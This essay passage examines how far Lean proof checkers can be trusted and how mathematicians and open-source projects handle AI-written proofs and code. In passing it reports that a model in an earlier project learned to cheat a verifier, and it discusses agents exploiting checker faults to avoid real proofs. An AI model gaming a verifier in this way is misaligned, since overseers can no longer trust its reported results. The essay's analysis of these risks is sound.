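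Compiled code has also led Lean to accept an invalid proof. In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Ilunga (2026) explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme request, its mathematical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean users can choose to let compiled code settle a step of a proof. Here, this allowed a proof that an empty text was not empty, and from that contradiction anything could be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that it relied on the compiler. But many readers would see the tick beside a theorem and never check that list.

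A program proved correct can still be exposed to bugs in the software that runs it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an attempt to break a verified compression program with unusual inputs, which exposed a memory fault in the Lean runtime.

People found all these faults by looking for them, often with AI. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI system exploit one on its own initiative to avoid finding a real proof. He has seen only publicity stunts in which people made an agent look sneaky. Lean still puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as proofs written to deceive. That seems the right policy, because a model in Philipp's earlier project did learn to cheat a verifier, and the stricter checks take little effort compared with finding out what a model was trying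 to do.

### A checker with a proof of its own

On 30 July, while on leave, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. After a few weeks the checker could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it had to do so much extra work for every proof that he gave up on it. The alternative was to prove once and for all that a checker accepts only valid proofs.

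The result was con-leche, which Lean began to supply in October. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote both the checker and a proof that whatever it accepts has a *model* in set theory. This means that the accepted definitions and theorems can all be interpreted as claims about sets, and that the theorems are true under this interpretation. "False" is not true under any such interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

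This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. It also doesn't slow checking down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel. If con-leche is sound, that run also shows that no theorem in Mathlib had depended on a fault in the official kernel.

Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it accept a bad proof. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate it into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's method. A user can run both checkers, and Rust's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to have the same fault as Lean's.

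### Whether the chain ends

Lean now comes with four checkers besides its official kernel. The reasons for trusting them differ.

| Checker | Main reason to trust it | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | Long use, and repairs after many attacks | Its C++ code, compiler and runtime |
| nanoda | A separate program by a different author | Its Rust code and compiler |
| lean4lean | A partly finished proof that it follows Lean's rules | The unfinished part, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
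| con-leche | A proof that everything it accepts has a model | The check of that proof, set theory, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | A proof that it follows con-leche's method | Con-leche's proof, Aeneas and the Rust compiler |

People wanted con-leche because the official kernel had faults, but that same kernel checked con-leche's proof, which makes the argument for trusting con-leche circular. A fault in the kernel could in principle have let through an invalid proof that a faulty checker was correct. Having con-leche check its own proof would not help, since a checker that accepted everything would accept that proof too.

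The circle is less damaging than it looks. Con-leche would be wrong about a theorem only if its code contained a mistake and the official kernel accepted its proof at exactly the place where the mistake should have shown up. A fault like July's does not let that happen by accident, because somebody has to build a special file to exploit it. Con-leche's proof is also a single unchanging file, so people can check it again with nanoda, and with the official kernel after each repair. For people who use con-leche, an undiscovered kernel fault now matters mostly when the kernel checks con-leche's own proof, whereas before it was a danger every time someone checked a new proof.

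The assumption about set theory can't be removed in this way. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean is consistent must assume something Lean cannot prove. According to *Lean4Lean*, Mario Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean is consistent if standard set theory, with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets, is consistent. Mathematicians have used standard set theory for about a century without meeting a contradiction. Trust in Lean's consistency therefore ultimately rests on a track record and a community's scrutiny, two of the things a mechanical check was supposed to make unnecessary. Still, that record is exceptionally good, and most of the rest of mathematics depends on it too.

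Someone also has to read the theorem about con-leche and confirm that de Moura describes it correctly. Con-ron deliberately follows con-leche's method, so if the theorem left something out, both new checkers would probably make the same mistakes, and comparing their results would not reveal them.

A checker depends on compilers and hardware as well as on its logic. Thompson warned that an attacker could hide changes in a processor's built-in instructions, where they would be almost impossible to find. Nobody has a proof that covers all three. People can only check each proof with several programs and machines made by different people, so that a bad proof has to get past all of them.

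### How much a second checker adds

That is worth a great deal if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the bad proofs, or one in a million. Now suppose that the second checker also accepts a tenth of the bad proofs that get past the first. Then both accept

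1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

of them, which is a hundred times as many. More checkers may not help. If the shared mistakes come from an unclear passage in the description of Lean's rules, every programmer who works from that description may misread it in the same way, and ten checkers would still let through about one bad proof in 10,000.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Some engineers hoped to make software safer by running several versions of a program and taking a majority vote. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million inputs, which Wheeler equates with about twenty years of use. Most versions were very reliable, but more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.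 Wheeler suggests this is probably because two programmers may both get the same part of a specification wrong if it is unusually complicated.

Wheeler argues that this result does not undermine his test for corrupt compilers. Both of his compilers handle just one piece of source code, and to defeat the test they would have to contain the same elaborate trick, which two programmers seem unlikely to write by mistake. The result applies much more directly to proof checkers, because an attacker can send them any file and look for the complicated places.

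The faults in Lean's checkers show both patterns.

| Fault in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| The one behind the Collatz disproof | Did not have it, but an old version had another fault | Had it |
| Those that Selsam's AI system found | Caught them all | Not reported |
| The later one that allowed another false proof | Had it | Probably did not have it |

Lean4lean shared the Collatz fault because Carneiro had based it on the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda is more independent, yet it had the later fault and lean4lean apparently did not. So a user who ran all three would have been better protected than one who ran only the most independent pair. These cases are too few to estimate how many mistakes any two checkers share.

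The calculation also assumes that bad proofs arrive at random. An attacker who knows a fault in each checker can exploit both in one file, as the Collatz disproof did, and that file will get past both checkers every time. People can still protect themselves by checking the file again next month, because it can't change and somebody may have repaired one of the checkers by then. An attacker can't know which faults will remain. Rechecking helps considerably in mathematics, but it helps less with a program that a bank has already been running for a month.

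### Shared errors among AI reviewers

Kernels cannot check whether a specification is complete or whether a formal statement matches the claim it is meant to express, so people increasingly ask AI systems to do so. Two AI reviewers may share far more mistakes than two kernels do, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This suggests that using a second good model from another company is not enough to make two reviews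 independent, although those models are now old and answering exam questions is different from reviewing a proof.

A review usually ends in a pass or a fail, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree. The useful figure is how many of one reviewer's misses the other catches. Suppose that two models each pass 100 out of 1,000 flawed specifications. If their misses were independent, the second model would catch about 90 of the first one's misses, and about 10 flawed specifications would get past both. If 60 get past both, the second model has caught only 40. Anyone with a collection of specifications that contain known flaws could measure this, and would learn more about a pair of reviewers than from their separate scores.

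Reviewers also share mistakes when they start from the same documents. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends Thompson's argument to teams of agents. In its example, one agent designs a program, another writes it, and others review and test it. A wrong assumption does little harm while the agents are still discussing the design, but once the code depends on it, later agents treat it as settled. Four agents may then approve the program based on one sentence that none of them checked. Pranav V and colleagues offer a way to describe such chains but do not measure how often they occur. A simple precaution would be to give at least one reviewer the customer's original request without the design.

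### Paulson's objection to large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worth having. Two days after Lean's developers repaired the Collatz fault, he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had passed. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) compares storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car everywhere in case yours breaks down. When a kernel did pass a false proof, the second check missed the error too.

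Paulson also thinks that storing complete proofs caused the Collatz fault. Systems that store them, such as Lean and Coq, tend to put a lot of machinery in the kernel, including the machinery for *inductive types*. These define objects by saying how to build them. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The Collatz fault was in this part of Lean. Isabelle and HOL Light derive such definitions from a few basic axioms. This is tedious, but it happens outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had faults too, though fewer than some other systems. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

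One reply, from De Moura's account of July, is that the disproof needed two unrelated faults to get past two checkers, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have stopped it. The August results strengthen this reply, since nanoda caught every mistake that Selsam's AI system found. Paulson could answer that these were demonstrations, not false theorems that someone had believed, and that nanoda did share the later fault. Both are partly right, since nanoda would clearly have made most of these attacks harder but could not be relied on to stop them all.

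Lean's developers have moved some way towards Paulson's view on the size of kernels. On 17 August Breitner announced a tool that builds every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the results behave as they should. Another programmer, Arthur Adjedj, is working on simpler kernels. If this work succeeds, Lean's users could have a small kernel and still keep their stored proofs.

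### Signs that checking is ahead of attack

Xena describes two opposite reactions to news that a theorem has a Lean proof. Some people say the theorem must be correct. Others say that the check is weak evidence, because Lean has had a serious fault and may have more, and because AI systems will cheat. Counting reported faults won't settle the argument, since a month with many reports may mean that the checkers are bad or only that people searched harder.

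A better measure would include the cost of the search. If $10,000 of AI searching found six faults one summer and $1 million found none the next, that would be good evidence that attacks had become much harder. A prize for the first false proof to get past every checker supplied with Lean would produce this kind of evidence, as long as the organisers published how much effort the unsuccessful entrants had put in.

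The number of false proofs that pass every checker matters more than the number that pass one. Lean's users can now run every supplied checker with one command, and de Moura has asked them to report any disagreement. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* invites people to submit test files that a checker ought to reject. Each new fault can be turned into such a file, and the results would show directly how many mistakes two checkers share.

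The time it takes to notice a false proof also matters. Lean's developers repaired the Collatz fault in an hour, but the disproof had been public for three days before anyone explained it. That disproof concerned a famous problem, and experts had good reason to doubt it. A false proof of a dull lemma that everyone expects to be true would not attract the same attention. Someone could measure how quickly people catch such proofs by planting a few in a large library, with its maintainers' permission.

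The size of machine-written proofs may be a bigger obstacle than attempts to fool the checkers. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer soon ran out of memory. He could not confirm that the proof compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean proof already has more than 50 million lines, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the current way of running outside checkers will not work at that scale. Lean's developers are trying to make proofs more compact to store and to let checkers recheck only what has changed. Until they succeed, fewer people will be able to recheck the largest machine-written proofs than smaller ones.

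## How mathematicians received proofs that no one could explain

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers and listed "OpenAI" as the author of each. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could explain in full. Mathematicians had to decide whether to accept these results before anyone understood them. They disagreed partly because "accept" can mean different things. A mathematician may believe a theorem is true without claiming to know it, and may use it for years before she can teach its proof.

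### OpenAI's October papers

The papers came from a model that OpenAI had not released. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 open problems and published its work on 372 of them. OpenAI described 63 per cent of these as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

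OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day of releasing them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with Lean code. By 10 October the company had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 papers make up about 2 per cent of the total, but that counts only papers in which someone had already found a mistake.

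Published figures for the release differ because people counted different things. Several papers may address one problem. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection for computer scientists, lists 73 papers on theoretical computer science in 40 groups.

| What was counted | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers posted on 6 October | 722 | Retraction Watch |
| Problems | 372 | Leech and colleagues |
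| Results | 377 | Quanta Magazine, according to Torres |
| Papers with some Lean code | About 45% of 722, or 325 | Xena |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 | Xena |
| Problems with a complete Lean proof | 42%, apparently of the 372, or 156 | Leech and colleagues |

About 400 papers had no Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes a note in which OpenAI warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

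OpenAI corrected mistakes in the papers quickly, as an author should, but no named person undertook to explain them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, calls it highly unusual for a company to be an author. He thinks OpenAI kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off its product. Anthropic had published a paper on number theory in August with Claude (2026) as the author, but a note names two mathematicians who re-derived the argument independently and "take responsibility for its communication".

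Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argued that mathematicians who prove a theorem take on duties to other mathematicians. They must explain what they did and which steps are new, and should improve on earlier authors' bad explanations of important ideas. Huiberts complained that OpenAI had spread 372 results over 719 files (the number left after the withdrawals), credited other people's ideas poorly and written proofs that were extremely hard to follow. She did not object to the use of AI in itself, and thought that an expert who prompts a model for a result accepts these duties. Some of OpenAI's customers were already writing up results that the company then published first.

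OpenAI had received advice on how to do this. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed mathematicians and received more than 600 replies. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), published a week before the release, the group proposed that a paper which some mathematician fully understands should go through a journal in the usual way. For a paper that nobody understands yet, it asked the company to:

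- search the literature and credit earlier ideas;
- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper;
- put it in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the prompts, the computing time and the estimated cost;
- formalise the proof as far as possible;
- say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- pay towards the work of understanding the result.

OpenAI followed some of the advisory group's requests. It disclosed the number of problems it had tried and supplied Lean code for many results, but it published prompts for only ten. It also used its own GitHub repository, though its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions a search for community-hosted alternatives. The group had also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of ignoring that request. AHM (2026) wrote that releasing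 over 700 files at once was "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power".

Most of these complaints concern credit, explanation and who controls research, so they could be justified even if every theorem were true. Volunteers did most of the work of checking whether the theorems were true. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every formal proof in the release and confirming that each was internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Comparing the formal statements with the papers was slower because somebody had to read both. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched the papers, and a month later Buzzard reported that some did not.

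### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's release was the opposite of OpenAI's in some ways. He put his own name to a single project he had worked on with Claude for months, though McBurnett quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code. He released no written proof because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres.

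The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof assistant and its library, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why by answering the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before Alpöge's announcement.

**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** The statement was already in Mathlib and is only a few lines long. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are excluded because the function is known to be zero there. The function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so 1 is excluded to keep that artificial value from affecting the statement.

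Loeffler and Stoll published their account of the Riemann statement 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit his proof. Experts in both Lean and number theory had also examined it. This is a much better position than the one Buzzard described for the classification of finite simple groups, where the definitions alone take thousands of lines that perhaps nobody has read carefully.

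Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without an error on the day of the announcement. He recorded his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes.

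A large project might fail to prove the intended theorem because it alters a definition or quietly assumes something it should prove. Sutherland found that this project's 8,322 Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official ones. Volunteers also wrote the theorem's statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two programs compared it with the statement in Alpöge's code, and both reported a match. Another check showed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

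Several programs checked the exported proof to test whether it depended on a bug in the kernel. The exported file contains only data, so code hidden in Alpöge's source files could not run and interfere. Nanoda accepted the proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a recent version of con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean at first accepted all but five files, which reached its limit on the number of steps. Those files passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

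When Sutherland updated his page that evening, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file in the project but was still checking the exported proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had given no result, because they could not handle one kind of definition in the code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron had all accepted the export.

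### What people contributed to the check

Programs compiled the files, compared the statements and checked every step. People had to judge whether a few lines of Mathlib, and the definitions they rely on, express what Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859. They also chose the tests, repaired the checkers after the summer's attacks and supplied the computers. Sutherland recommends a machine with about 100 gigabytes of memory for repeating the main test, so most mathematicians who believe the result are relying on someone else's report.

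Claude was involved in the checking as well as the proof. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and so did Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, as he says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Claude had also written con-leche. Claude's word that its own proof had passed would not have been enough evidence, but Sutherland published his logs, the files and a digital fingerprint of each one, so that anyone could repeat the tests and detect a changed file. Rubinstein also got the same verdict on different machines from Nanoda, a separate program by another author.

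The evidence soon became stronger. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in two editions. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant for readers, and the other has about 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted the shorter edition, including the versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean. Far more people can now run the check, but the rewrite is not an independent discovery of the theorem, because Sernau's team started from Alpöge's proof.

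On the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, AHM (2026) wrote that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. This is literally true, because every checker could share an undiscovered fault, but it is also true of any long proof by people. Mathematicians relied on the 15,000-page classification of finite simple groups for decades with much weaker evidence. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem by any standard of correctness that mathematicians have applied to one another's proofs.

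### A readable proof that failed

On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another attempt on the same problem, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without using AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil published it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems "identified with the assistance of different AI models".

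About ninety people then worked through the draft with their coding agents and translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many small errors need not invalidate a long draft, but the group also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The draft therefore assumes something as strong as its conclusion, and the hypothesis would follow only if somebody proved that step separately.

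Unlike Alpöge's code, Masullo's draft was written for people, had an author who could answer questions about every page, and was being studied by an expert. Anyone who judged the two releases on those grounds would have trusted the wrong one. This is only one comparison, and an unfinished draft is a poor representative of what mathematicians publish, so we can infer little from it about how often proofs by people are wrong.

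Masullo had set out his reasoning, so readers could still find the step that everything depended on and tell him what he would have to prove. They could also confirm errors the models found, for instance by working through a counterexample to a false statement. The episode is some of the best evidence so far that AI systems can be useful referees, although their success here depended on people willing to check their output.

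### Whether mathematicians know that the theorem is true

"At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said of Alpöge's result, in a remark that McBurnett quotes. He did not question whether it is true. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist at Princeton, had drawn the same distinction before either release. He wrote that if AI systems turned out to be better at proving deep theorems than he expected, mathematicians would be "knowing that statements of great interest to us are true (proven!)" without understanding why. Sarnak found this prospect troubling, but he still described it as knowledge. Gamburd (2026) quotes the passage as a warning in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

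De Toffoli and Duede say that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anybody's word. In practice mathematicians often trust colleagues in other fields, but in principle each of them could check the argument alone. A proof can give them this independence only if people can understand and share it. De Toffoli and Duede think this is the sense of "proof" that matters, and in this sense the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is not a proof.

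De Toffoli and Duede's argument fits a mathematician who has only read the announcement, since she is relying on testimony. It fits less well if she downloads the file and checks it with nanoda herself. She still hasn't followed the reasoning, but she is relying on a program whose code she can read rather than on Alpöge's word. De Toffoli and Duede can reply that she doesn't know why the theorem holds. That is correct, but not all of her reasons for believing the theorem have to come from understanding it.

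Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he will not know the results claimed by OpenAI until he has studied them and convinced himself. To explain why, he borrows an idea from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue in which a prover tries to establish a claim and a sceptic, whose role Lean automates, refuses to believe it until the argument leaves no choice.

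Friedman thinks people learn by doubting, and that they lose something when a machine checks claims for them. He takes an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Suppose you doubt the claim that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. You try to picture a line that crosses it three times, and as you fail, you begin to see why it can't be done. Someone who only receives a certificate that the claim is true doesn't learn why.

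That account describes well what a certificate leaves out, but it sets a very strict standard for knowledge. Almost nobody has studied the whole classification of finite simple groups, and most mathematicians have never gone through the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If they don't know these theorems, then mathematicians ordinarily rely on things they don't know, and machine-made proofs only add to them. The account also uses "authority" for both an expert's judgement and a Lean check, though a reader can rerun only the check on her own computer.

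The situation was new because nobody understood the reasons the theorem was true. Someone who believed Fermat's Last Theorem on a colleague's word in 2000 relied on a chain of testimony that led back to people who had followed the proof. John Hardwig had this kind of chain in mind when he defended relying on experts. On 20 November, the chain for the Riemann hypothesis led back to programs and the people who had tested them. A reliabilist will say that this is enough for knowledge, because the programs are reliable. Someone who thinks knowledge needs a person who grasps the evidence will say that mathematicians had only well-founded belief. Either could sensibly use the theorem in a proof the next morning, so it makes little practical difference whether we call it knowledge or well-founded belief.

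### Whether the proof has become part of mathematics

Terence Tao kept this question apart from the question of truth. In Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, he listed three results that Alpöge and others had just announced, all made with AI, in order of how "digested" they were:

1. A proof about an idealised fluid without friction, which its three authors had written so that people could read it.
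2. A proof about ordinary fluids, whose strategy was clear but which still needed proper writing up.
3. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean.

All three proofs came with Lean code, so Tao's order reflects how well people had understood each proof, not how certain each theorem was. He expected mathematicians to need time to digest the third, but noted that they at least had "a human author to communicate with". On the same day, AHM had said that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for the proof, or even to understand it. Alpöge could not have explained the whole proof, but he had guided the work for months, which gave others a starting point for understanding it.

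In a lecture that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. In the last stage, which he called canonicalisation, a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Forcing went through such a stage after Paul Cohen introduced it.

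Gamburd explains why this now needs deliberate effort. For three centuries, he writes, publishing a theorem announced a result, identified its contributors and showed that somebody understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions because only a person who understood a deep theorem could produce one. Alpöge's release announced a result and named its contributors, but did not show that anyone understood it. OpenAI's October papers did not even name the people involved.

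In September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, Gamburd predicted that machines would soon produce proofs too tangled for anyone to understand in a lifetime. Ten weeks later, Alpöge's 17-million-line proof looked like one of them. But a version about 57 times shorter appeared within five days, so much of the original length was unnecessary. Nobody has yet shown that a person could not eventually follow the argument.

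Several people began to write up the proof for human readers. Rubinstein, working with Claude and two other AI systems, posted 164 pages on 21 November and 265 pages the next day. His guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A reader can see how the argument ends and what she would still have to take from the Lean code.

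Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that also lists the steps it assumes without proof, and Bartosz Naskręcki made an interactive map that links the argument to the code. McBurnett points out that AI systems did much of the drafting. Page counts are therefore a poor measure of understanding, since a model can produce 265 fluent pages overnight. Tao has called AI's record at explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones. The number of steps a guide leaves unproved is a better measure of understanding. If Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses are reduced to five and then to none, and number theorists agree that they can follow the proofs, people will have understood a good deal of the argument.

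Some institutions have started to ask for evidence that authors understand their papers. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires an author of each paper submitted for 2027 to explain it on video. Someone who had only typed a prompt would probably struggle to do this convincingly. But the rule tests the author more than the theorem. A person can give a clear talk about a false result, and the rule would keep out a correct proof that nobody yet understood.

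AHM objected to the whole approach. It argued that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because attempts to prove it had guided the growth of large areas of mathematics, and that Alpöge's announcement "fails to advance mathematical understanding in the same way". The objection was fair on 20 November, but it would be much weaker if mathematicians found ideas in the Lean code that they could use elsewhere.

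### What later use would show

People can use the theorem without understanding its proof. Alpöge's code also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that help to describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime. It tries smaller numbers one after another, looking for one that exposes n as composite. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, it is enough to try every number up to

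2(ln n)².

For a number of 100 digits, this is at most about 106,000. Until November, a programmer who stopped there was relying on a conjecture. Claude and Alpöge have since proved it, and she doesn't need to know anything about how they did so to rely on the result.

Use of this kind will show what mathematicians are willing to rely on, but it will add little to the evidence that the theorem is true. They had already spent decades deriving consequences from the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisations without meeting a contradiction, so another decade without one would be no surprise even if the proof were wrong. Theorems in many papers begin with the words "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis". If mathematicians drop that condition wherever Alpöge's result covers it, and journals let them, they will have accepted the theorem in practice.

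Reusing the method would show more. Within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to related functions for whole families of number systems, although the result depends on three published theorems that Axiom did not formalise. An argument that carries over to new cases is more general than a long list of special calculations. But because AI systems again did much of the work, the extension is not good evidence that any person understands the method.

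Better evidence of understanding would be a number theorist who could predict, before anyone ran a model, which extensions of the method would succeed and where it would fail, or a lecturer who could answer graduate students' questions about the main inequality without consulting the code. If the theorem appears in hundreds of papers by 2036 and still nobody can teach its proof, mathematicians will have shown that they can accept a result without understanding it. The four-colour theorem came close to this, but people always understood the plan of its proof.

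## Whether someone else can answer for work a machine wrote

Number theorists can use the Riemann hypothesis for years before anyone can teach its proof, but a program's users need someone to repair it when it fails and perhaps pay for the harm. If an AI system wrote the program, people or companies that did not write it have to do this. A *signatory* is a person who submits machine-written work and formally takes responsibility for it.

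### What a signatory certifies

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, have had signatories of a kind for twenty years. A contributor to Linux ends each patch, or proposed change, with the words "Signed-off-by" and her name. According to QEMU's *Code provenance*, the same line is compulsory in QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another. It refers to a short text called the *Developer Certificate of Origin*. The Linux project introduced this in 2004, after a company called SCO alleged that Linux contained code it owned. A contributor who signs certifies one of three things:

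- (a) She created the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- (b) The patch is based on earlier work which, as far as she knows, has an open-source licence that allows her to submit it.
- (c) Another person who certified (a), (b) or (c) gave her the patch, and she has not changed it.

She also agrees that the project may keep a public record of her contribution indefinitely.

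The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works. A contributor could truthfully sign a patch that deletes every user's files, as long as she wrote it herself. The signature gives the project someone to contact and blame if the code turns out to belong to somebody else.

Code from an AI system doesn't fit the certificate well. Clause (c) requires another person to have certified the code, and a model isn't a person. Clause (b) requires the contributor to know something about the earlier work, but she can rarely tell what a model's output is based on. She may be able to use clause (a) if she did part of the work herself, though the less she did, the harder this is to defend.

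Some projects therefore require submitters to promise more. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a sign-off and requires the human submitter to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. This goes beyond the certificate by making the submitter answer for the code's quality as well as its origin.

### Projects that ban AI-written code and projects that accept it

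NetBSD, another operating system, added a rule on AI to its guidelines in May 2024. The rule appears in *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), under an existing ban on "tainted code", meaning code the project may have no right to distribute. NetBSD presumes that code from a language model is tainted, and developers need written approval from the project's core team to include it. In 2025, the code of conduct for the programming language Zig had a broader ban, which covered using language models for patches, bug reports or even comments.

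QEMU's ban also began as a legal precaution. The project reasoned in *define policy forbidding use of "AI" / LLM code generators* that contributors could not credibly certify the origin of AI output, but it was open to reconsidering once the law was clearer. In May 2026 the QEMU developer Paolo Bonzini proposed a narrower rule in *relax policy on AI-generated contributions*. Bonzini (2026) points out that projects that accept AI-written code have so far had no serious legal trouble. He would allow AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, because people could easily remove these if a copyright problem appeared later. Using AI for core code would still require a maintainer's agreement in advance.

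Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, asked why an individual maintainer should be able to make exceptions if the purpose is to limit how much code QEMU might have to remove. He was least enthusiastic about AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only people can check whether documentation is right. Documentation should also record what the programmers intended, and a model that writes it from the code can only describe what the code does. A reader who compared the documentation with the code would find that they agreed, even if both were wrong.

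The compiler project LLVM accepts AI-written code under a "human in the loop" policy. It adopted the policy after nuisance contributions increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must read everything a model produced before asking anyone else to review it, and must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM always treats the contributor as the author. It also asks contributors to label submissions with substantial AI content, and bans agents that act in the project's forums without human approval.

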